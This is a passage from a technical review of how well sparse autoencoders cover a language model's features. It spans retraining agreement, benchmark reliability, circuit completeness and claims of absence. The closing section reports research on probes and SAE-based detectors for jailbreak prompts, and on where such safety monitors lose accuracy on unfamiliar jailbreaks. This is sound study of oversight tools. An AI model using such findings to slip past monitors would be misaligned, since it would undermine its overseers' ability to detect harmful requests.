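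*Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) builds on this experiment with sequences of ten tokens. An alphabet of three tokens gives 29,524 possible histories of up to nine tokens, most of which may lead an observer to different beliefs. But all these beliefs lie in a plane, which a handful of latents could span. An SAE could also cover the plane with hundreds of latents, each active in one small region. Both dictionaries could preserve the belief, but a researcher would see a simple structure only in the one with few latents.

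*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) tried to recover such beliefs without labels. The test model learned from five independent hidden processes at once. Levinson trained an SAE on it, grouped the latents and fitted a triangle or similar shape to each group. This procedure found all five processes and gave each shape the right number of corners, but the recovered beliefs matched the true ones with an average $R^2$ of only 0.61. The error may come from the SAE, the grouping or the fitted shapes, so 0.61 measures the whole procedure, not the SAE alone.

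He then applied the procedure to Gemma 2 9B and examined 13 promising groups of latents. In five of them, position within the fitted shape predicted the model's next token better than the best single latent did. Levinson regards this as evidence against mere tiling. I doubt that the test can rule tiling out, because a latent that covers one region can't distinguish positions in the others, so position within the whole shape would predict better even if the latents were only tiles. A fairer test would compare position with all the latents in the group. Only one of the five groups also scored higher than the randomly formed groups when he used it to steer the model, so Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

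### Whether retraining finds the same latents

If larger and better-trained SAEs were approaching a model's true list of features, separate training runs should increasingly agree. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with SAEs trained on 500 million. They paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent had a counterpart if both pairings gave it the same partner. A strict match also required both cosine similarities to exceed 0.7. The table gives the percentage of latents that met each criterion for Gemma 2 2B.

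| SAE | Activations | Has a counterpart | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67 | 2 |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80 | 17 |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83 | 29 |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76 | 28 |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83 | 41 |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85 | 47 |

At 25 million activations, reconstruction was already very close to the reference, but only 17% of the BatchTopK latents had a strict match. A researcher who stopped training when reconstruction looked finished would have a largely different dictionary from one who continued. More data clearly improved agreement but did not consistently reduce absorption or make the latents easier to describe.

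The choice of training data matters too. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples with samples chosen to be as varied as possible. A language model could describe the latents from the varied samples more accurately in 79% of comparisons, but the reconstructions were worse.

These figures may overstate the agreement. Of three example pairs that the researchers list, two have the same index number in both SAEs. This would be extremely unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights, so they probably started from the same ones. If so, some of the matches may come from the shared starting weights rather than from the data. Comparing SAEs with different starting weights would be a harder test. Ghosh and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that such SAEs learn substantially different latents from the same data.

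Autoencoders from different training runs can learn different latents and still recover the same representations from the model. Ghosh and colleagues also cite Gerasimov and others, who found that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and lie in subspaces that recur between runs. Bhalla and colleagues' explanation is that latents can tile a curved feature in many equally good ways, and each run may find a different one.

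This explanation needs features with more dimensions than the weekday circle has, because rotated tilings of a circle would count as strict matches. If two SAEs each cover a circle with eight latents and one set is rotated by half a step, the nearest directions have a cosine similarity of 0.92, well above the threshold of 0.7. With four latents each, the worst case is 0.71. For a feature with six dimensions and two latents per dimension, the similarity could fall as low as 0.41. Absorption and different combinations of simple features could also produce mismatches without any curved features.

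### Changing what the SAE assumes

Scaling up an SAE doesn't change its assumptions, including that each feature is a single direction and that each input can be treated separately. Lamsiyah and colleagues review designs that change these assumptions. Some represent a feature as a subspace or curve. Others use the order of the text. One kind encourages latents to change smoothly from token to token, and another separates what the context makes predictable from what is new.

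The right assumption about feature frequencies can matter more than the autoencoder's size. In the artificial dataset with 128 known features, the Group Bias Adaptation method recovered all of them when its settings covered the full range of feature frequencies, but 3.9% when the settings were wrong. Researchers knew the true frequencies in that dataset, but they don't know them for a language model.

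The Othello model represents discs as "mine" or "theirs", so a disc's label switches with every move even if the disc stays where it is. An SAE that penalised latents for changing over time would therefore discourage latents that track these labels, though it might do better at recovering squares that are still empty.

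## Estimating coverage in language models

Researchers don't have a list of a language model's true features, so they use substitutes to estimate coverage. They check SAEs against concepts that the model evidently knows, build the features of one small task by hand, run suites of indirect tests, or create artificial data from features they chose themselves. Each substitute measures coverage against a different total, so the same SAE can get very different coverage figures without any of them being wrong.

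### Lists of concepts the model knows

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's mid-sized commercial model. The SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

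To test whether a concept had its own latent, the researchers gave Sonnet a prompt ending in the concept's name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman". They took the five latents most active on the last token and had Sonnet describe what each one responds to. A human rater then judged whether any of the descriptions was specific to the concept. A latent described as responding to mid-20th century physicists, "especially" Feynman, would barely have passed, and one described as responding to physicists "such as" Feynman would have failed.

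Sonnet could name all the London boroughs and dozens of streets in many of them. But the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest SAE.

How often a concept occurs seems to explain much of what was missing. The researchers studied chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts per category, and counted each name in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Elements that appeared often in this text almost always had a latent, but rare or absent ones did not. In every category, an SAE had about an even chance of containing a concept when the concept's frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. The table gives this value for the three SAEs.

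| Latents | Dead | Live | 1 / live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.0 million | once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | once in 11.7 million tokens |

The largest dictionary is 32 times the size of the smallest, but the rarest concepts it captures are only about 11 times rarer, because most of the added latents are dead. By the same rule, capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens requires about a billion live latents.

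The result of such a test therefore depends on how many rare concepts are on the list. For example, a list might contain 100 concepts whose frequencies are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from one in 100,000 tokens to one in a billion. If the threshold were sharp, the largest SAE would cover about 52 of them. If we dropped every concept rarer than one in 10 million tokens, the same SAE would cover all the rest.

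The frequency rule doesn't show whether a gap comes from the SAE or the language model. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on a mixture of text very similar to Sonnet's training data, so concepts that were rare in the SAEs' data were also rare in Sonnet's. Training the SAE on text about London should help if Sonnet represents a borough clearly and the SAE's training data had too few examples of it, but it may not help if Sonnet's own representation is weak.

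A combination of latents may represent a concept that has no latent of its own, but the test used by Templeton and colleagues counts such a concept as a miss. In their example, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State together identify New York City.

In other ways the test is lenient. A latent for Hackney passes if it is active on one prompt, even if it is inactive on half the other mentions of Hackney, because the test doesn't measure recall. A latent that only detects the word could pass too. Many of the latents for countries clearly do more than this, since they are also active on descriptions that don't name the country.

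Not all the latents in a larger dictionary represent new concepts. A latent for San Francisco in the smallest SAE corresponded to two latents in the middle-sized SAE and eleven more specific ones in the largest. But the larger SAEs also had latents for earthquakes, which had no counterpart among the nearby latents in the smallest.

The 60% figure applies to one list, and Templeton and colleagues didn't treat it as an estimate for the whole model. They had no estimate of how many features Sonnet has, but thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer than the total. They expected that finding all the features in every layer with 2024 methods would take much more compute than training Sonnet had.

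### Building the features of one task by hand

A narrow enough task may need only a handful of features, so researchers can try to construct all of them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) did this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* for the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Other researchers had already identified the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for this task.

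Makelov and colleagues described each prompt by three attributes: the repeated name (John), the other name (Mary), and which of the two comes first. For each value of an attribute, they averaged the activations over all prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average. An activation is then approximately

$$a \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{repeated name}} + u_{\text{other name}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

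This is a supervised dictionary, with exactly three active features per prompt. To change "Mary" to "Anna", one subtracts Mary's vector and adds Anna's. In over 80% of cases, such edits led to the same predicted next word as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt that contained the other name. A good sparse description of these activations therefore exists, so if an SAE scores poorly, the lack of one can't be the reason.

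They trained some SAEs on prompts from the task and others on ordinary web text, and compared both with the supervised dictionary in three ways:

- Approximation: they replaced activations with the SAE's reconstructions to see whether GPT-2 could still do the task. They also removed the reconstruction and kept only the error, to see whether GPT-2 then failed.
- Control: they tried to change one attribute by removing and adding a limited number of latents. An algorithm chose the latents separately for each prompt, so an SAE could do well without using the researchers' three attributes.
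- Interpretability: they calculated F1 scores for latents as detectors of names and word order, and of combinations such as a group of up to ten names.

The SAEs trained on the task approximated the activations less well than the supervised dictionary, and the web-text SAEs were worse still. The differences in control were larger. Editing with the supervised dictionary requires swapping only one vector for another. Changing up to six latents in the task SAEs could edit the word order, but had only a small effect on the non-repeated name. The web-text SAEs often needed 32 or more changes, which comes close to replacing the entire activation because most of these SAEs had only 2 to 12 active latents on ordinary text.

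The web-text SAEs would have looked better if judged only on interpretability, because they had many latents with high F1 scores, of much the same kinds as those in the task SAEs. An SAE can therefore contain recognisable latents for a task's features even when researchers can't use it to change those features cleanly.

Makelov and colleagues also trained task SAEs with decoder directions fixed at their random starting values. These gave much less control than ordinary task SAEs but about as much as the web-text SAEs. The comparison with the web-text SAEs somewhat favours the random directions, because their encoders were trained on the task. The web-text SAEs were also early and not exhaustively tuned.

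Using the supervised dictionary, Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs can miss features for a reason unrelated to rarity, which they call occlusion. A feature that matters to the model can apparently go missing because a slightly stronger one shares the same activation. In one attention head, the repeated and non-repeated names influence the prediction by about the same amount, but over a wide range of settings, SAEs found latents for many of the non-repeated names and few of the repeated ones. The vectors for the repeated names were slightly shorter, and when the researchers shrank those for the non-repeated names, the SAEs found more of the repeated ones.

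Control tests can also give an SAE too much credit. Lamsiyah and colleagues construct an example, based on other work by Makelov, in which activations have three coordinates and the output is the sum of the last two. Input A has the activation $(2, 0, 1)$ and input B has $(0, 0, 0)$, so their outputs are 1 and 0. If we copy A's component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ into B's activation, we get

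$$(0,0,0) + (1,1,0) = (1,1,0)$$

and B's output becomes 1, the same as A's. The edit appears to have found the feature that distinguishes the inputs. But the model's own outputs differ because of the third coordinate, which the edit never touched. A dictionary with a latent for $(1, 1, 0)$ would pass a control test without containing the feature that the model uses.

The method also requires researchers to know which attributes of a task matter before they build the dictionary, and few behaviours of a large language model are understood that well.

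### Benchmark suites

Instead of looking for one complete list, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, combined eight kinds of measurement and applied them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Some concern reconstruction or practical uses such as removing knowledge from a model. These bear more directly on what the latents contain:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How well a classifier that uses only a few latents detects attributes such as language or profession |
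| Absorption | How often a specialised latent replaces a general one |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents changes a chosen attribute of an entity without side effects |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting latents for gender, for example, removes gender bias from a classifier of professions |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting latents for one profession damages only the classifier for that profession |
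| Automated interpretability | How well a language model's description of a latent predicts when it is active |

Sparse probing is the closest method to the coverage score for boards, since it tests whether a few latents detect a listed property. Automated interpretability does not measure completeness, because it starts from the latents and does not lower an SAE's score for missing concepts.

SAEBench found that gains on the usual proxies, such as reconstruction at a given sparsity, don't reliably lead to better practical performance. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size together, did slightly worse than other designs on those proxies but much better at separating features from one another, and this advantage grew with the size of the SAE.

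In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who helped build the suite, audited six of its tests. He first ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, then used the variation to calculate how far apart two SAEs must score for a single run of each to show a real difference. The required gap was 0.035 for sparse probing with one latent, but only 0.004 for a newer version that uses the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues. For targeted probe perturbation with 50 deleted latents, the required gap was 0.083, nearly as large as the average score of 0.094.

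He then tested SAEs at different points in training. With 500 latents deleted, the scores for both spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. He also compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, training each three times. He could confidently distinguish differences between the variants from chance on only 7 of 34 measures, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

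Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the two failing tests. The version with 113 tasks was the most reliable, but it also separated similar SAEs poorly. A small improvement on one of these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a new SAE captures more of the model.

### Artificial data with a known answer

Repeated runs can show only that a test is consistent. To check whether it measures recovery, Chanin used a synthetic model with 16,384 feature directions. Each activation is a sparse sum of these directions plus a constant. As in language, a few features are common and most are rare, and many occur only when a more general one does.

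He trained 35 SAEs of five designs on this data, each with 4,096 latents. One of his measures of true quality pairs every latent with a different feature so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall, and averages their similarity:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096} \sum_{j=1}^{4096} \big| \cos(w_j, d_{\pi(j)}) \big|$$

Here $w_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$, and $d_{\pi(j)}$ is the feature paired with that latent. MCC stands for mean correlation coefficient. Chanin then ranked the SAEs by MCC and by their benchmark scores. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed.

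Sparse probing tracked the MCC fairly well. For combinations of features, such as "both of these are present", the scores of probes with 16 latents had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the MCC. But for single features, the same probes were more than 99% accurate on almost every SAE, while the MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An SAE can therefore get a nearly perfect probing score even if its latents match the true features rather poorly.

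Targeted probe perturbation had a rank correlation of −0.03 at its standard setting. Spurious correlation removal ranked 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above a perfect SAE. Chanin had built the perfect SAE from the true directions and activations of the first 4,096 features, which are roughly the most common ones.

That perfect SAE has an MCC of 1 even though 12,288 features have no latent. The MCC averages over latents, so it measures whether each latent matches a real feature, and features without a latent don't lower it. The SAE covers 25% of the features and, if feature frequency is exactly proportional to 1/rank, about 87% of feature occurrences.

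Cut-offs cause further trouble. In the TopK example from Lamsiyah and colleagues, where recovery dropped to 23.4% when more latents could be active, a feature counts as recovered only if its alignment with a latent reaches 0.9. Suppose that alignment means cosine similarity, and that a latent's direction consists of one feature plus half as much of another at right angles. Its similarity to the main feature is

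$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.5^2}} = 0.894$$

so the feature counts as lost. The fall to 23.4% may therefore partly reflect latents that became slightly impure. An average similarity, reported next to the percentage, would show how many were near misses.

#### A language model with known parts

Synthetic activations contain no language and perform no computation. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) wanted a known answer inside a real, if tiny, language model, so in *Sparse Transformer* they trained a five-layer transformer on simple children's stories. They forced each MLP to keep only the 8 most active of its 8,192 neurons, so its output is exactly a sum of 8 known vectors, the kind of structure SAEs assume.

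These neurons are much easier to interpret than those in an ordinary transformer that predicts text equally well. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could tell texts that activate it from texts that don't with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for the ordinary transformer.

The researchers trained an SAE on the output of one MLP. They also trained a transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input. Both had 8,192 latents, of which 8 could be active. For each true vector, the researchers found the most similar latent direction and averaged the cosine similarities.

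| Dictionary | Normalised squared error | Similarity to the true vectors |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.038 | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |

The ranking stayed the same with 4 or 16 active latents and with two other SAE designs.

The SAE's similarity was low even though the output was a sparse sum, the researchers gave the SAE the right number of latents and the right sparsity, and its reconstruction was very accurate. Different sets of 8 vectors can add up to nearly the same output, so an SAE can't identify which set the MLP used from the output alone. Neurons that are seldom or never active may also lower the average, since it counts every neuron equally.

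The SAE's similarity of 0.465 is even less impressive when compared with chance. The vectors have 256 dimensions, and the closest of 8,192 random directions to any given vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.24 on average. If chance is 0% and a perfect match is 100%, the SAE scores about 30% and the transcoder about 62%.

The transcoder has an advantage here that it wouldn't have in an ordinary model, because it has the same structure as the sparse MLP and would reproduce it exactly with the right weights. A transcoder also learns only what one MLP adds to the residual stream, whereas the SAEs for Othello and chess describe everything the stream contains. So a better transcoder score for one layer doesn't show that transcoders would recover more of the board state than SAEs do.

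### Random baselines

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a dictionary that had learned nothing would get. Researchers can randomise the language model's weights to test whether the score depends on what the model learned, or randomise parts of the SAE, as Makelov and colleagues did, to test whether it depends on what the SAE learned.

Heap and others trained SAEs on randomised language models. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, these SAEs had aggregate scores similar to those of SAEs for trained models in several settings, so the metrics do not necessarily distinguish learned computation from structure that exists without training. In chess, by contrast, SAEs recovered almost none of the board from a model with random weights.

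The type of property probably accounts for the difference. A transformer with random weights still carries information about the current token in its residual stream. An SAE can turn that information into latents for particular words, and a language model will describe them accurately. Identifying the piece on a square, however, requires a network to combine many earlier moves. A test therefore separates trained models from random ones only if its properties require computation. Single-word concepts such as chemical elements are a poor choice unless the test uses passages that describe the concept without naming it.

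In 2026, Korznikov and others also compared trained SAEs with baselines that use random features. Chanin reports that the baselines did as well as the trained SAEs on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. The trained SAEs may still have learned something that these tests are too easy to detect. But high scores that random baselines can match don't support a claim that an SAE has recovered most of a model's features.

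The model's own neurons are another baseline. In Othello models, they already detect part of the board. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of latents from their smallest SAE with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the latents, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so the SAE seems to provide something here that single neurons don't.

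### What a coverage figure should state

A claim that an SAE captures some percentage of a model's features can be checked only if it comes with the following information:

- The list of properties, including who chose them and whether rare properties count as much as common ones.
- The readout, which may be the best single latent, a probe on several latents or an edit, together with any cut-off for counting a property as recovered.
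- The baseline, meaning the score of the same test on a model with random weights, on an SAE with random directions, or preferably on both.
- The ceiling, meaning the score of a supervised probe or dictionary on the same activations, and the highest score that the formula allows.
- L0 and the number of live latents.
- The data distribution, both for training the SAE and for testing it.

L0, the number of active latents, belongs on the list partly because its effect depends on the readout. In Chanin's synthetic data, the similarity between latents and features stayed high as L0 increased. But for most SAE designs, a score for whether latents are active at the right times fell beyond a certain L0. The ranking of two SAEs can therefore depend on both the readout and L0.

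With a baseline and a ceiling, one can put a score on a common scale:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{SAE} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

For the chess property "still has a queen", the SAE scored 0.97, the random-weight control 0.95 and the probe 1.00. The corrected score is 0.40, but because the three inputs are rounded, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6. A report should therefore give the original scores as well.

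The result for London boroughs comes with a list, a readout, a limit on L0 and a description of the training data, but it has no baseline or ceiling. Training a probe for each borough on the same layer of Sonnet would provide the ceiling. If the probes recognised every borough from descriptions that don't name it, the layer would contain the information, and the missing 40% would be due to the dictionary or the search for single latents. If the probes also recognised only about 60%, most of the gap could be due to limits in what the layer represents.

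## What an incomplete dictionary allows one to claim

Researchers measure coverage to draw conclusions about a model, such as that a feature causes some behaviour or that the model does not represent a certain plan. Some of these conclusions depend much more than others on what the SAE failed to learn.

### Claims that a feature drives behaviour

One latent is enough to show that a model represents and uses a feature, provided that the latent detects the feature and that editing the latent changes what the model does. Gaps elsewhere in the dictionary don't weaken this evidence.

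Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, collected both kinds of evidence for BT4, a network from the Leela Chess Zero project. BT4 plays far better than Chess-GPT, reaching grandmaster level without searching through future moves. It also receives the board directly, with one token per square, so the interesting question is how it evaluates a position. For each of BT4's 15 layers, they trained a transcoder to replace the MLP and a sparse attention module (Lorsa) to replace the attention heads. Each transcoder and each Lorsa has 16,384 latents, with 30 active on each square.

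They then wrote rules for some of the latents and tested them. A latent for enemy knights had 100% precision and recall. Another latent marks the square from which BT4 is about to move a piece, with 88.0% precision but only 1.7% recall. Such a latent is still evidence that the model represents the square. But finding that deleting it had no effect would show very little, because the latent is off in nearly all the cases it is supposed to detect.

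In one position, White can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and ranked a pawn capture higher. Deleting the latent that detects White's pawn on g2 raised the probability of the checkmate to 90.6%, and removing the g2 pawn from the board raised it to 91.7%. The close match is good evidence that this latent contains most of the information about the pawn that BT4 uses in this position.

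Their explanation of why the pawn matters is less secure. They think the pawn makes BT4 treat its queen as protected, which favours a cautious move. Deleting the pawn latent did weaken a later latent for queen exchanges by 37%. But when they suppressed the queen-exchange latent directly, subtracting twice its normal contribution, the checkmate gained at most 3.6 percentage points, so most of the 62-point rise must have come about in other ways.

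### Claims that a circuit explains an output

A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour, so missing parts matter more here. Lin and colleagues built a circuit for each move by deleting latents one at a time, keeping the 200 that most affected the move's probability, and linking those that strongly affect each other. They chose these 200 from about 57,600 active latents (30 on each of 64 squares in each of 30 modules).

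Every replacement module had an average error below 0.3 of the length of the original output and explained more than 0.6 of the variance. These limits are compatible because variance excludes a module's average output. An error of 0.3 is 9% of the squared length, while 0.6 leaves 40% of the variance unexplained, so a module at both limits would have a variance of only about 0.09/0.40, or 22%, of its squared output. The rest would be a constant, which a dictionary can reproduce with a fixed offset, so explained variance is more informative. Lin and colleagues measure fidelity one module at a time and give no score for a whole circuit.

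In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) record what their circuits leave out. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents each read from one layer and help reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When they replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with these reconstructions, the top prediction stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original model predicted wrongly or with high confidence.

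To study a single prompt, researchers add the dictionary's reconstruction errors back in and freeze the attention patterns. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but only because the added errors supply what the dictionary missed. Researchers draw the result as an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the possible outputs. Each edge shows how much one node contributes to another. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method can't explain where the errors come from.

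Two scores measure how much the graph relies on error nodes. Both use the absolute strengths of the edges, scaled so that each node's inputs add up to 1. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, with more weight on influential nodes.

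Suppose that an output gets 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error node, and that the latent gets half its input from a token and half from another error node. The two scores are then

$$\text{replacement} = 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.8} = 0.67$$

For one of Ameisen and colleagues' example prompts, completeness was 0.80 and replacement 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but replacement fell to 0.37. The likely reason is that single-layer transcoders need longer chains of latents. On another prompt, the average path had 3.7 steps with them and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder. If every step preserves a share equal to the completeness score, the expected replacement scores are

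$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60, \qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$$

which is close to the real ones, though the agreement may be partly luck because the path lengths come from a different prompt. By the same reasoning, a chain of ten steps with a completeness of 0.80 would have a replacement score of only 0.11. A dictionary can therefore account for most of the input at every step and still leave a long computation mostly unexplained.

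Pruning a graph to make it readable reduces its completeness further. For one prompt, going from 236 nodes to 55 lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. The paper's diagrams often show even fewer nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these diagrams.

The scores also don't measure anything the method holds fixed, such as attention. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)". It doesn't show how the model identified this option as correct, because that step depends on attention. High scores don't show that the transcoder computes the output the same way as the model, either. One layer after an edit, its effects on the transcoder version and on the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably in later layers.

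Other work on circuits uses "complete" in a stricter sense. As *an evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* explains, a complete circuit contains every node that the model uses for the task. To test this, one removes the same set of nodes $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the whole model $M$, and compares their performance $F$:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

The difference should be small for every choice of $K$ within the circuit. Suppose either of two latents is enough to produce an answer, but the circuit contains only one of them. The circuit works perfectly on its own, but removing that latent makes it fail, while the model still succeeds through the other latent.

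*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls this an OR gate and combines two kinds of experiment to find such cases. Corrupting either latent alone in a normal run changes nothing, because the other still produces the answer, but restoring either one in a corrupted run recovers the answer, which reveals both. But if the dictionary has no latent for the second route, neither experiment can identify that route.

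A circuit may also explain only part of an output. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, found that a small subgraph, mostly from the early layers, can reproduce the most probable part of a language model's predictions. Such a subgraph might explain little about improbable outputs, which could include those that most worry safety researchers.

### Claims that something is absent

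For claims of absence, coverage matters most. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a model represents some concept $X$. If it does, searching the SAE's latents would reveal $X$ with probability $d$. Ignoring false alarms, the probability that the model represents $X$ after the search has found nothing is

$$P(X \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{0.3\,(1-d)}{0.3\,(1-d) + 0.7}$$

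With $d = 0.8$, this is 0.06/0.76, or 0.08. With $d = 0.5$, it is 0.15/0.85, or 0.18, so the search has lowered the original probability by less than half.

An SAE's average coverage is usually the wrong value for $d$. Suppose a model has 900 common features, of which the SAE reveals 85%, and 100 rare ones, of which it reveals 35%. Average coverage is then 80%, which gives a remaining probability of 0.08. But if $X$ is one of the rare features, $d$ is 0.35 and the remaining probability is 0.22. SAEs tend to miss rare concepts, as the tests on Claude 3 Sonnet showed, and many of the concepts that matter for safety are probably rare in ordinary text.

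Unusual inputs cause a related problem. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a scrambled-letter request for malware, which the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. They could not have predicted this from a high average completeness score on ordinary prompts.

The search itself can also fail when the SAE has the right latent. The latent must be active on the texts that the researcher examines, and the researcher must recognise what it means. If the SAE contains the latent with probability 0.8 and each of these further steps succeeds with probability 0.8, then $d$ is only

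$$0.8^3 = 0.51$$

Searching a second SAE helps only if it misses different things from the first. Two independent searches with $d = 0.5$ would lower the probability to 0.10. But if both SAEs miss $X$ because it is rare in the same training data, the probability stays at 0.18.

The conclusion that a model contains nothing alarming is harder to support because it covers many concepts at once. Suppose there are 20 alarming concepts, and the model has an independent 0.05 probability of containing each one. The chance that it contains at least one is 64%. If a search with $d = 0.5$ finds none of them, that chance falls only to about 40%.

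If a researcher can name $X$ and has labelled examples, training a probe is usually a better test. When a probe that would detect a represented $X$ with probability 0.95 fails to find it, the probability that the model represents $X$ falls from 0.3 to 0.02. But a probe can also miss something the model represents, as the first linear probes on Othello-GPT did. To estimate $d$ for an SAE, one could train similar concepts into copies of the model and count how many the search finds.

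Some claims of absence are easy to overlook. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 evaluates different moves largely in parallel, partly because the 100 most influential latents for its top two moves overlap by only 7.05% on average. This inference assumes that different latents represent different features. If the dictionary splits a feature into several latents, two moves could use the same feature but have no latents in common. Their causal evidence is stronger. In positions where BT4 strongly preferred one move, deleting a latent changed later latents for the same move by 67.1% on average, but latents for the other move by only 1.8%.

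### Claims about a share of the model

A dictionary's scores do not give the percentage of a model that researchers understand, since a person must still work out what each latent means. The scores also vary with the measure chosen. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues built for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, so it reproduced 88.5% by that measure. It preserved the top prediction on 50% of the test prompts, and on one example prompt it scored 80% for completeness and 61% for replacement.

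The fraction of features recovered would be closer to what people have in mind, but it varies widely even for artificial data, where the features are known. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the features, whereas the well-tuned SAE that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe recovered nearly all the features in its dataset. Neither result is a reasonable estimate for a language model.

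Reporting a score on one stated test, such as a replacement score of 0.61 on a given prompt, makes a more modest claim that other researchers can check.

### Detecting problems

A detector can be useful even if nobody understands most of the model. Cao and colleagues tested whether the activations of Othello-GPT reveal an illegal move, without training the detector on examples of illegal moves. They measured how far the activation travels between one move and the next:

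$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert_2$$

Here $z_t$ is the activation at move $t$. The test compared each step between successive activations with the usual step at the same point in legal games. It then compared the four steps starting at the suspect move with the four before it. Steps that became unusually short counted as a sign of an illegal move.

On the raw activations, the detector had an AUROC of 0.68. It did better on moves that trapped no discs (0.76) than on moves to occupied squares (0.60). Cao and colleagues then measured the steps between SAE latent activations instead. Several of their eight SAEs improved the result, and the best, a gated SAE, reached about 0.75. This figure is slightly inflated because they picked the best of the eight on the same games. Distances between the SAE's latent activations separated legal from illegal moves better than distances between raw activations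 did, even though the SAE added no information about the game.

A linear probe trained on labelled legal and illegal moves had an AUROC of 0.94. Cao and colleagues tested it on different games, so the comparison with the sparse dictionary isn't exact, but the probe clearly did much better.

The unsupervised detector is also far from practical use. At the threshold that best balanced missed illegal moves against false alarms, the version for raw activations caught 66% of illegal moves and wrongly flagged 32% of legal ones. When Othello-GPT generated 1,000 games, 115 contained an illegal move, or roughly one illegal move in 500. At that rate, the detector would produce about 240 false alarms for every illegal move it caught. The test also used illegal moves that the researchers had inserted into games, so it doesn't show how well the detector would catch the model's own mistakes.

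In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that probes also beat SAEs on a more practical task, detecting harmful requests to the language model Gemma 2 9B. Some of these requests used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The researchers trained their detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others, and included harmless requests that looked harmful.

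A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. A detector using a single latent did much worse and could not fit even the training data. A detector using about 20 latents fitted the training data well but did clearly worse than the probe on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. These scored 0.0018 lower than probes on the raw activations on familiar kinds of data, but 0.048 lower on the new data. Testing only on familiar data would have suggested that the SAE kept nearly all the relevant information. The loss was largest on unfamiliar jailbreaks, which a safety monitor would need to detect.

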